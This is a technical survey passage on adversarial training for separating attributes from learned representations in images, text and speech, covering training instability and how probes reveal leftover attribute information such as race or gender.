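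Lample and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps and found this gradual increase critical. If λ is too high, the images become blurry, and if it is too low, the edits have little effect.

"Fader Networks" compares its method with IcGAN, which trains an image generator first and then an encoder to invert it. People judged whether the images looked like real photographs and whether they showed the intended attribute.

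| Images | Judged real: mouth / smile / glasses | Attribute correct: mouth / smile / glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.6% / 87.0% / 88.6% | 89.0% / 88.3% / 97.6% |
| Fader, reconstructed | 88.4% / 75.2% / 78.8% | 91.8% / 90.1% / 94.5% |
| Fader, attribute changed | 79.0% / 31.4% / 45.3% | 66.2% / 97.1% / 76.6% |
| IcGAN, attribute changed | 11.4% / 22.9% / 9.6% | 10.1% / 9.9% / 47.5% |

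Fader Networks did far better than IcGAN, but its successful edits did not always look natural. Changing a smile worked 97% of the time, yet fewer than a third of the resulting images passed as real, even at 64 × 64 resolution.

### An adversary that reads decoded images

A year earlier, Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, had placed the adversary after the decoder. They wanted to handle people and objects that were absent from the training data, so a fixed list of values for S would not do. Their encoder outputs two blocks, one for identity and one for everything else, such as pose. The training labels record only the identity in each image. Each training step uses two images of one character, A and A′, and an image B of another:

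1. The encoder splits each image into its two blocks.
2. The decoder reconstructs A from A's pose block and A's identity block, and again from A's pose block and the identity block of A′.
3. The decoder combines A's pose block with B's identity block. No true image exists for comparison, so a discriminator that knows B's label judges whether the result looks like a real image of B.
4. The discriminator trains on real images of B and on these swapped ones.

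If the pose block carried A's identity and the decoder used it, the swapped image would look like A and the discriminator could reject it. Mathieu and colleagues trained new two-layer probes to predict identity, or toy category, from each block.

| Test images | Error from pose block | Error from identity block | Error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game characters | 59.8% | 5.2% | 60.7% |
| Toys | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
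| Faces | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

The pose block was almost useless to these probes, although the discriminator had never read it directly.

That outcome is not guaranteed, because an adversary that takes images as input can detect leaked information only if the decoder uses it. A strong enough adversary that takes the code as input can detect the leak even if the decoder ignores it, but it can't detect an unnatural edit like the smiles above because it never receives an image. Neither adversary checks that an edit preserves the person's pose.

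Grundhuber and Habets (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, measured a kind of leak that decoded output does not reveal. They studied a speech codec, a network that compresses recordings, with one block for the speech and another for the acoustics of the room. Training swaps blocks between recordings and compares the results with the correct sound. In one version, a probe picked the correct speaker out of 100 with 83.1% accuracy from the speech block and 26.3% from the room block. They describe speaker identity as largely confined to the speech block, though 26.3% is still far above chance.

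Information about the room leaked much more. Probes on the speech block predicted reverberation time with a correlation above 0.75, compared with about 0.9 for probes on the room block. Swapping penalises information about the speaker in the room block, but nothing penalises information about the room in the speech block, because the decoder can ignore it. Measures of sound quality did not reveal the leak. Grundhuber and Habets suggest adding gradient reversal to the speech block.

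### The shortcut: one block carries everything

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, analysed two ways separation can fail. They trained on pairs of images showing the same car from different viewpoints. The decoder reconstructed image 1 from the viewpoint block of image 1 and the car block of image 2.

In the shortcut, the viewpoint block stores a complete description of the image and the decoder ignores the car block. Reconstruction is perfect. But when the decoder combines the viewpoint block of image 3, which shows another car, with the car block of image 1, it outputs image 3.

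Adversarial training prevents this failure. The discriminator receives real pairs, which are two images of the same car, and fake pairs, which are image 1 and an image decoded from the viewpoint block of image 3 and the car block of image 1. Under the shortcut, fake pairs show two different cars, which real pairs never do. To match the real pairs, the decoder must always produce the car shown in image 1. Image 3 contains no information about that car, so the decoder has to get it from the car block. This argument assumes a perfect discriminator and training that reaches the global optimum.

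Szabó and colleagues tested this on renderings of about 3,000 cars from 24 viewpoints. Without the adversary, transfer got worse as the viewpoint block grew from 2 to 128 numbers, but adding the adversary removed the effect of block size. Keeping the viewpoint block small also prevents the shortcut, but finding the right size takes trial and error. An adversary that takes the code as input counters the shortcut more directly, because a complete description of the image includes S.

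Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, found an extreme case in a model of handwritten digits. The model had a content block for the digit and a style block that training pushed towards a normal distribution. When they combined the content block of one digit with the style block of another, the decoder drew the style block's digit 96.5% of the time. The style block's overall distribution was almost exactly normal, but each digit occupied its own region within it.

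Bach and colleagues then compared four ways to remove the digit from the style block. Gradient reversal worked best, cutting a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 21% (chance is 10%). The other three methods left it between 37% and 46%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Removing the digit is still not enough for someone who wants to generate new images by drawing the two blocks separately. Bach and colleagues split the resulting mismatch into four terms:

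I(content; style | digit) + I(style; digit) + the distance of each block from the distribution used to sample it.

The first term is positive if, for example, both blocks encode the slant of a seven. Gradient reversal targets only the second term. The estimate of the first term was 0.0037 with no intervention, 0.0044 with gradient reversal, and 0.0016 with a penalty aimed at the first term.

### The ambiguity: a code that means different things

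The second failure that Szabó and colleagues analysed is harder to detect. Suppose there are two equally common types of car, A and B, and every viewpoint angle from −180° to 180° is equally likely. An encoder could store the true angle for type A and the negative of the angle for type B. This passes every test in training:

- Reconstruction is perfect, because the decoder knows the type of car and can reverse the sign for type B.
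- The stored angle has the same distribution for both types, so an adversary that reads the code does no better than chance.
- If the user transfers the viewpoint of an A at +30° to a B, the decoder draws the B at −30°. This is a perfectly normal image of a B, so an adversary that reads images accepts it.

The viewpoint is still wrong. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each type of car has its own reference direction. They prove that it can arise whenever two viewpoints are equally likely, since an encoder can swap those two viewpoints for half of the cars.

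Adversarial training can't fix this problem, because a discriminator compares distributions and both encoders produce the same ones. The encoder that aligned two domains with their classes swapped went undetected for the same reason. Fixing the problem requires information that connects the two reference directions, such as pairs of different cars seen from the same viewpoint.

The ambiguity does not always appear in practice. Szabó and colleagues did not see it with cars on a white background. When they put photographs behind the cars, most viewpoints still transferred correctly, but some did not. They suggest that the more complex images caused the errors.

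### What reconstruction and independence recover

Shaham, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable*, prove what the conditional design can recover under ideal conditions. Let X = f(U, S), where S is the observed attribute and U is everything else. They assume that

- U and S are independent;
- f is invertible, so X determines both of them;
- the decoder reconstructs X perfectly from Z and S, including on new data;
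- Z is independent of S.

Then H(Z) = H(U) and I(U;Z|S) = H(U). For discrete variables, the proof takes four steps:

1. X and the pair (U, S) determine each other, so H(X) = H(U) + H(S).
2. X also determines Z and S, and the decoder recovers X from them, so H(X) = H(Z) + H(S).
3. Subtracting H(S) from both gives H(Z) = H(U).
4. Once S is known, Z determines X and therefore U. So no uncertainty about U remains, and I(U;Z|S) = H(U).

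Shaham and colleagues describe this as recovering U up to an entropy-preserving transformation. The result is strong compared with the case where both variables are hidden, which has no general solution for nonlinear mixtures.

However, the guarantee holds only when S is known, and the transformation can differ for each value of S. For example, let U and S be independent fair bits and let Z = U XOR S, which is 1 only when U and S differ. All the assumptions hold, because Z is independent of S, and Z and S together determine U. But Z alone gives no information about U, and decoding with a changed S also flips U, which is the reference ambiguity again.

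If U were 1 only 30% of the time, the trick would fail, because Z would be 1 in 30% of cases when S = 0 and in 70% when S = 1. The trick does work when U is continuous, because for one value of S, the encoder can replace each value of U with the one at the opposite percentile without changing the distribution.

The assumption that U and S are independent is also hard to satisfy. For instance, beards are much more common on men, so a code that is independent of gender can't simply record whether there is a beard. Shaham and colleagues add that training often misses the global optimum and that their result does not cover noisy data.

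The method still had some success with real data. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen record both her heartbeat and the fetus's, while electrodes on her chest record essentially only hers. With the chest signal as S, the code should contain the fetal heartbeat. Averaged over 60 recordings, the strength of the fetal rhythm relative to the mother's rose from 0.30 in the raw signal to 1.84 in the code. The best of four older methods reached 1.32, but results varied so much between women (a standard deviation of about 2) that the new method's advantage is uncertain.

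### Does changing the sentiment of text require separation?

Many researchers applied the same idea to text, usually treating a review's sentiment as its style. They tried to turn a positive review into a negative one about the same subject, without matched pairs to learn from.

*Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, Bahuleyan and colleagues, 2018) encodes each sentence as a style vector of 8 numbers and a content vector of 128. It adds four small classifiers. One predicts sentiment from the style vector, and another predicts the sentence's words from the content vector, leaving out sentiment words and common words such as "the". The encoder learns to make both predictions more accurate. The other two classifiers are adversaries that try to predict sentiment from the content vector and words from the style vector. The encoder maximises the entropy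 of their predictions, which pushes them towards giving every answer the same probability. To change a sentence's sentiment, the method keeps its content vector and replaces its style vector with the average style vector for the new sentiment.

They then trained classifiers to predict sentiment from each part. These are the results for the variational version of their model:

| Input to the classifier | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
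|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the majority) | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Content vector | 69.7% | 69.3% |
| Style vector | 97.4% | 81.0% |

On Amazon, the content vector's accuracy was 18 points above guessing, compared with only 30 for the style vector. John and colleagues understate this when they call the content vector's accuracy only slightly better than guessing. Their adversaries were also single-layer classifiers, which put little pressure on the encoder to remove nonlinear traces of sentiment.

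A separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 93.4% of rewritten Yelp sentences, compared with 81.8% for the best earlier method. With reconstruction alone, the figure was 10.6%. Adding the sentiment adversary raised it to 78.2%, and adding the sentiment classifier as well raised it to 91.2%. The two word-based losses added only about 2 points, but they raised word overlap with the original sentences from 0.17 to 0.47.

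In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018, which appeared in 2019 as *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting*), Subramanian, Lample and colleagues questioned whether such adversaries achieve separation at all. They trained a text version of a Fader Network with different adversarial weights. After each run, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the discriminator's architecture.

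| Adversarial weight | Discriminator during training | New classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the discriminator's accuracy was close to chance, yet the new classifier still recovered sentiment 85% of the time. This shows that the discriminator's own accuracy is poor evidence of separation. It doesn't directly contradict John and colleagues, whose model had a different code and extra losses.

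Subramanian and colleagues also argued that separation is unnecessary. They replaced the adversary with back-translation. The model rewrites a review with a randomly chosen sentiment, then learns to restore the original review from that rewrite and the original sentiment. Another loss trains it to repair reviews with missing or shuffled words, which encourages the decoder to use the supplied sentiment. The code may still contain the old sentiment, as long as the decoder learns to overwrite it.

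The evaluation measured how often a rewrite had the requested sentiment and how much of the original wording it kept (on a scale from 0 to 100).

| Version | Requested sentiment | Wording kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, no adversary | 87% | 54.5 |
| With an adversary added | 86% | 45.5 |
| Without back-translation | 86% | 32.8 |

The adversary made the rewrites less faithful and did not improve control. This is good evidence that separation is optional for editing text. Separation matters more when the code has to hide the attribute from whoever uses it next, which back-translation does nothing to ensure. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) listed methods that do not separate style from content as the most recent approach.

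### Style and speech since 2025

Recent work on text has moved from sentiment to the style of individual authors, where it is harder to say what should be separated. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies the author of a scientific abstract. It was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. When the abstracts kept their topic but lost their author's style, it was still right 31.0% of the time. A high score for "style" can therefore come largely from content. *Style or Content?* (2026) proposes testing this directly by checking whether a linear map of a style classifier's internal representation is enough to find the same passage written in another style.

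*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to split representations of news headlines into content and style using reconstruction and similarity losses. The separation worked poorly because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) assumes that language models only partly separate style from content. Its method, which uses no adversary, identifies directions in a model's activations that carry content and removes them from the training data while the model learns an author's style.

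In speech, the attribute to separate is usually the speaker's voice. Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kanade*, compared codecs that represent a recording as a stream of content tokens plus a global part for constant features such as the voice. FACodec uses gradient reversal to keep speaker information out of the content tokens. Kanade limits the content stream to 12.5 or 25 tokens per second instead of using an adversary. This is the small-block remedy for the shortcut, since a narrow stream has no room to repeat what is in the global part. Huang and colleagues trained new networks to identify the speaker from the content tokens and from the global part.

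| Codec | Speaker identified from content tokens | Speaker identified from global part |
|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Kanade, 25 tokens per second | 0.3% | 78.6% |

FACodec put almost all the speaker information in the wrong part of its representation. But it also differs from Kanade in other ways, including its rate of 480 tokens per second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient reversal. Kanade's separation is also incomplete. In a test of whether two recordings come from the same speaker, its content tokens gave an error rate of 36.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

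Speaker identification can also exaggerate a leak. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) points out that speaker-recognition systems use habits such as speaking rate as well as the sound of the voice. They could therefore identify someone from a code that no longer contains the voice's timbre. The paper instead tests whether a probe can predict average pitch, pitch variation and brightness. Speaking habits probably don't explain most of FACodec's 76.8%, though. Kanade's tokens also preserve much of the intonation and rhythm, yet the same test identified almost no speakers from them.

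## Why training is unstable and a fooled discriminator proves little

Minimax training can fail even when the objective is simple and has only one solution. Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, while another chooses y to maximise it. The only point where neither can gain by moving is x = y = 0. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size η, the updates are

x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

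The squared distance from the solution becomes (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the players further away. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and by 64% over 100 steps. The players also rotate around the solution by 5.7 degrees per step, or more than one and a half turns in total.

Training an encoder against a discriminator can cycle instead of converging. Let x describe how the representation signals a binary variable S. High values of the representation go with S = 1 when x is positive and with S = 0 when x is negative, so only x = 0 hides S. Let y be the weight that a linear discriminator gives to this signal. If x and y are both positive, the discriminator beats chance, so the encoder lowers x and continues past zero for as long as y stays positive. Once x is negative, the discriminator does worse than chance because its weight is still positive.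 It then learns a negative weight, and the encoder raises x again. S can be read from the representation during almost all of this cycle, including when the discriminator fails.

In the xy game, neither smaller steps nor alternating updates make the players converge. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 5% instead of 64%. If they take turns, so that each update to y uses the new x, the distance stays roughly constant.

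Real objectives also contain terms that pull the networks towards a solution. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, calculated how strong this pull must be for training to converge. They treated DANN as a game between the encoder, the label predictor and the discriminator, and studied the matrix that describes the updates near a solution. In each eigenvalue a + ib of this matrix, a is negative when the updates pull towards the solution, and b measures rotation. When rotation dominates, training converges only if the learning rate is below about −2a/(b² − a²). In their example, a is −3 and b is about 99, which gives a limit of roughly 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives.) In the xy game a is 0, so training doesn't converge at any learning rate.

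The discriminator also lags behind the encoder, because every encoder update changes the representation the discriminator was trained on. The encoder gets an adversarial gradient only for the information about S that the discriminator currently uses, so it can lower the adversarial term by moving that information to a part of the representation that the discriminator has not yet learned to use.

Training is also sensitive to the adversary's weight λ. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained a tweet sentiment classifier to hide race. Raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 made the classifier both fairer and more accurate, but above about 16 it became more biased again. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports that the wrong settings make training diverge quickly.

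### A discriminator that is confidently wrong

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to maximise the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. For a binary S, this loss is 0.693 nats at chance, but it has no upper limit. It rises to 2.3 nats when the discriminator gives the true value a probability of 10%, and to 4.6 nats at 1%. The encoder can therefore keep increasing the loss after the discriminator has reached chance, by making it confidently wrong. If the discriminator's accuracy falls to 0%, flipping its answers gives the correct value of S every time.

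The earlier one-number example, in which the discriminator gives the true value a probability of σ(2z), shows the problem. The last three columns give the direction in which the encoder pushes z, and how strongly, under three losses.

| z | Probability of the true value | Gradient reversal | Rewarding the wrong answer | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | −0.005 | −2.00 | −0.03 |
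| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.54 | −1.46 | −0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | −1.46 | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| −3 | 0.002 | −2.00 | −0.005 | +0.03 |

Gradient reversal pushes z down in every row, and pushes hardest when the discriminator is already wrong. Fader Networks rewards the encoder when the discriminator gives the wrong answer, so it also keeps pushing z down after the discriminator is at chance. Only the maximum-entropy loss pushes the discriminator's output toward 0.5 from both sides and stops there.

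Roy and Boddeti (2019) proposed this third loss in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*. The discriminator still learns to predict S, but the encoder minimises the divergence between the discriminator's output and a uniform distribution. In their example, S has three possible values and the first is true. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same cross-entropy loss, because both assign a probability of 0.33 to the true value. But the first has an entropy of 1.01 nats and the second 1.10, so only the maximum-entropy loss favours the second. The encoder's updates also need no labels for S, so it can learn from examples where S is unknown.

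With an optimal discriminator, the average entropy of the output is H(S|Z), so both losses lead to the same solution. They differ only when the discriminator is not optimal, which in practice is most of the time. A uniform target is then slightly wrong if the values of S are not equally common. For example, if 90% of examples have S = 1, a discriminator with no information about S should give S = 1 a probability of 0.9, not 0.5.

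Roy and Boddeti tested a game in which each network had a single weight. With the task predictor switched off, the ordinary adversarial loss made the weights circle the solution, while the maximum-entropy loss made them converge. On photographs of 38 faces lit from five directions, both methods identified 89% of the people correctly. A new probe recovered the lighting direction 40% of the time with the maximum-entropy loss and 57% with the ordinary loss, both well above the 20% expected by chance. On census records, probes recovered gender 65.5% and 67.7% of the time. About two-thirds of the people in those records are men, so always guessing "male" would do about as well, and neither score is evidence of leakage.

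### Remedies for unstable training

Training the discriminator more should reduce its lag. But with gradient reversal, a better discriminator can also weaken the encoder's gradient, as in the first row of the table. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried training the discriminator for several epochs before the encoder responded to it, and restarting it from new weights at regular intervals. Neither worked better than their simpler remedies.

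There is also no settled rule for setting the adversary's learning rate relative to the main model's. Schmidhuber gave his predictors ten times the learning rate of his encoder, whereas Han and colleagues gave their discriminators a tenth of the main model's rate. Neither paper reports a comparison with the opposite choice.

Gradient clipping caps the size of each gradient. Jung and Kim (2020), in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, used it while training a speech synthesiser to remove the speaker's identity from its text representation. They reasoned that a single outlier can produce a very large gradient in the speaker classifier, which then disrupts the text encoder. Listeners preferred the adversarially trained voices, but every version used clipping, so the effect of clipping alone is unknown.

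Some evidence suggests that normalisation inside the discriminator helps. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) reimplemented CDAN, a variant of DANN whose discriminator also uses class information. Their version averaged 68.4% accuracy on the target domains of Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, compared with 63.8% in the original CDAN paper. They attribute the difference to a batch normalisation layer in the discriminator. This layer rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance across the batch. Other differences between the two implementations may also have contributed.

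Rangwani and colleagues mainly proposed smoothing, which means searching for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Each update moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They smoothed the two parts of the objective separately in a transfer from artworks to clip art.

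| Loss smoothed | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3% |
| Task loss | 55.7% |
| Adversarial loss | 51.0% |
| Both | 54.9% |

Smoothing the adversarial loss weakened the discriminator, so the encoder received a poorer estimate of the difference between the domains. Smoothing only the task loss raised average accuracy over the twelve Office-Home transfers from 68.4% to 69.5%. With a vision transformer as the encoder, average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.4%.

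Better game solvers address the rotation itself. Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a second-order Runge–Kutta method. If v(w) is the vector of all the players' gradients at weights w, the update is

w ← w − (η/2)[v(w) + v(w − ηv(w))].

The method takes a trial step, calculates the gradients again, and moves along the average of the two sets of gradients. An older method called extra-gradient also takes the trial step but moves along the second set alone. The methods give the following results in the xy game, starting at a distance of 1 with η = 0.1.

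| Method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradient steps | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 1.001 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 |

In the toy game, Runge–Kutta follows the circle almost exactly, and only extra-gradient approaches the solution. The ranking changed when Acuna and colleagues trained DANN on handwritten digits. Runge–Kutta did best, while extra-gradient did worse than plain gradient descent and failed at learning rates above 0.006. The toy game has no inward pull, so it is weak evidence about which solver suits a game that has one.

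On a larger transfer, from rendered objects to real photographs, Runge–Kutta raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. It raised a newer adversarial method's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and reduced training from 29,500 steps to 10,500. Each Runge–Kutta step requires two gradient calculations, but the total number of gradient calculations was still lower.

These gains from normalisation, smoothing and better solvers are all in accuracy on the target domain. Neither paper tested whether a new probe could still identify the domain, so the methods may improve accuracy without making the representation more independent of the domain.

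### Several adversaries, or none

An encoder that fools one discriminator may not fool several. However, discriminators with the same architecture and input tend to learn the same features, even from different starting weights. Han and colleagues therefore trained three discriminators with an extra penalty that pushes their hidden representations to be orthogonal, so that each finds S in a different way.

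The experiment used tweets in African American English and Standard American English, with dialect as a proxy for race. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% of those in the other were sad. The test data were balanced. The table shows averages over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier recognises positive tweets.

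| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap (points) | Race read from hidden layer | Race read from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three discriminators | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse discriminators | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diversity reduced the gap and made it more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs instead of 3.8 for one discriminator. The classifier had stopped using much of the information about race, but a linear probe could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as without any adversary. Han and colleagues partly attribute this to the pretrained text encoder beneath the trained layers, which they kept fixed.

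Moyer and colleagues remove the game altogether. Their bound starts from the identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), which holds because the encoder computes Z from the input X alone. A decoder that receives both Z and S gives a lower limit on the second term, so

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + E[−log p(X|Z,S)].

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so training minimises the total information in Z plus the decoder's reconstruction loss, and all the networks minimise this same sum. With an ideal decoder, a nat of information about S adds one nat to the first term without reducing the second, because the decoder already has S. A nat about anything else also adds one nat, but it can reduce the reconstruction loss by one. Moyer and colleagues report that this method matched or exceeded adversarial methods on fairness benchmarks. It requires a good decoder and a way to estimate or bound I(Z;X), which can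 be hard for complex inputs.

### A discriminator at chance and a probe above it

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a discriminator at chance means that S is gone. They trained a small recurrent network to classify tweets by sentiment, or by whether the tweet mentioned another user. They took the sentiment labels from emojis and removed the emojis and user names from the text.

The hidden attributes were race, gender and age, each reduced to two values. The race labels came from an earlier model that used each tweet author's location and words, so they are closely tied to dialect. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 users. Each attribute had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, balanced so that guessing scores 50% on both the task and the attribute.

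During training with gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy fell to within four points of 50% in every case. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same training data. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Network trained to predict it | Probe, no adversary | Probe, with adversary |
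|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new probe 56.0% on the same tweets. Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the gender leakage.

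Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training failed to remove the targeted information even from the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained and tested within the training set scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the failure was not limited to new tweets. On 166,000 new tweets, the probe for race in the sentiment task scored 59.7%, higher than on the development set.

They also tried to strengthen the adversary:

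- More hidden units, from 500 up to 8,000, never helped in the sentiment task. For gender, 8,000 units reduced the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, while for age the best size was 500.
- Raising λ to 3 in the sentiment task increased the probe's accuracy to 60.2%. At 5, the sentiment classifier itself stayed at 50%.
- Five adversaries at once reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and 54.1% for gender. With ten, the main task could not be learned.
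- Extra layers, dropout and combinations of the other remedies brought no further improvement.

Leakage was worse when the attribute was correlated with the task. In a version where 80% of the tweets in each sentiment class came from one racial group, the probe scored 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Five adversaries lowered the probe's score to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%.

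Elazar and Goldberg located the leak by combining parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one. The probe scored 67.8% with the leaky recurrent layer and protected word vectors, and 59.3% with the protected recurrent layer and leaky word vectors, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer. The word vectors contributed too. Tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, whose vectors had probably received too few updates to lose their association with one group.

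### The same probes on other data

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the probes had found general signs of gender and age or patterns specific to one collection of tweets. They repeated the experiment, then applied the probes to other data without retraining them.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
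|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| A third set of tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original collection, most scores were close to 50%, even for the encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original experiment had not shown a bias that would affect decisions on new data. They also showed ten of the most confidently classified tweets to 28 people, who could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

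This weakens the claim about gender and age, but it does not show that the attributes were absent. A probe that fails on hotel reviews may have learned a pattern that reviews don't share, and a review's representation may still reveal the reviewer's gender in another way. Testing this would require training a new probe on the reviews. The study also did not cover race, where the original leakage was greatest and the probe had already succeeded on new tweets from the same corpus.

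### Probes that use correlated features

A probe can predict a concept well by relying on other features that correlate with it. If women wrote most of the positive reviews in a data set, a probe for gender can do well by detecting sentiment. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use such correlated features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

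The proof concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In the four examples below, the sign of the first feature gives the task label and the sign of the second gives the concept.

| Example | Task feature | Concept feature | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 3 | −2.8 |
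| d | 1 | −3 | 2.8 |

A probe that uses only the concept feature classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally also classifies them all correctly, and its margin is 1.41 because the two features agree on a and b, the examples nearest the boundary. The probe with the largest margin therefore mixes concept and task.

Some erasure methods repeatedly train a linear probe and delete the direction it uses. Here, the first deletion makes a and b identical, so task accuracy drops from 100% to at most 75%. The concept is still readable in c and d, but a second deletion would remove everything left in the representation.

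To look for this damage in language models, Kumar and colleagues started with a "clean" classifier, trained only on examples with the same value of the concept so that it had no reason to use the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, repeated deletion eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early could also leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than before. In a synthetic task where the labels agreed 80% of the time, this had already happened by the time accuracy began to drop.

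For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, an encoder that still uses the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that doesn't, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. In experiments, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. It also made a clean classifier start using the concept.

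The "spuriousness score", |1 − A/A*|, measures how much a classifier relies on the correlation between task and concept. A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority of examples where the usual correlation is reversed, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

Whether losing correlated task features counts as damage depends on the goal. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that change when the concept changes. Statistical independence also requires removing features that predict S without being caused by it, so a designer who wants independence must accept some of this loss. A probe is the wrong measure for a designer who only wants the classifier to stop using S, as the results with diverse discriminators showed.

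### How to test for leakage

Recent work continues to find leaks that training did not reveal. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reported that nonlinear probes could partly recover attributes that earlier methods were meant to erase, including an adversarial method that fine-tunes the whole language model. The speaker information in FACodec's content tokens is another example.

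A probe that succeeds on held-out data proves that the representation contains information about S. A probe that fails proves much less, because a different probe might succeed. A sound test therefore makes it as easy as possible for the probe to succeed:

1. Freeze the encoder and discard the discriminator. Train new probes from several random starts.
2. Use data that played no part in adversarial training, and keep the people or sources used for training the probe separate from those used for testing it. To find out whether a leak is general, apply the probe unchanged to other data sets. To find out whether those data sets leak in their own way, train a new probe on each.
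3. Try several classes of probe, such as linear classifiers, kernel methods and neural networks, and report the best result. A linear probe at chance establishes only linear guardedness.
4. Increase the probe's capacity and training data until its accuracy on held-out examples stops rising. As controls, train the same probe on an encoder that had no adversary and on randomly shuffled labels. The first control shows whether the probe can find the attribute at all, and the second should score at chance.
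5. State the chance level and the uncertainty. For unbalanced attributes, chance is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. On 10,000 balanced test examples, the standard error is half a percentage point, so 52% is already clear evidence of leakage. A score well below chance is evidence too, because flipping the answers would put it above chance.
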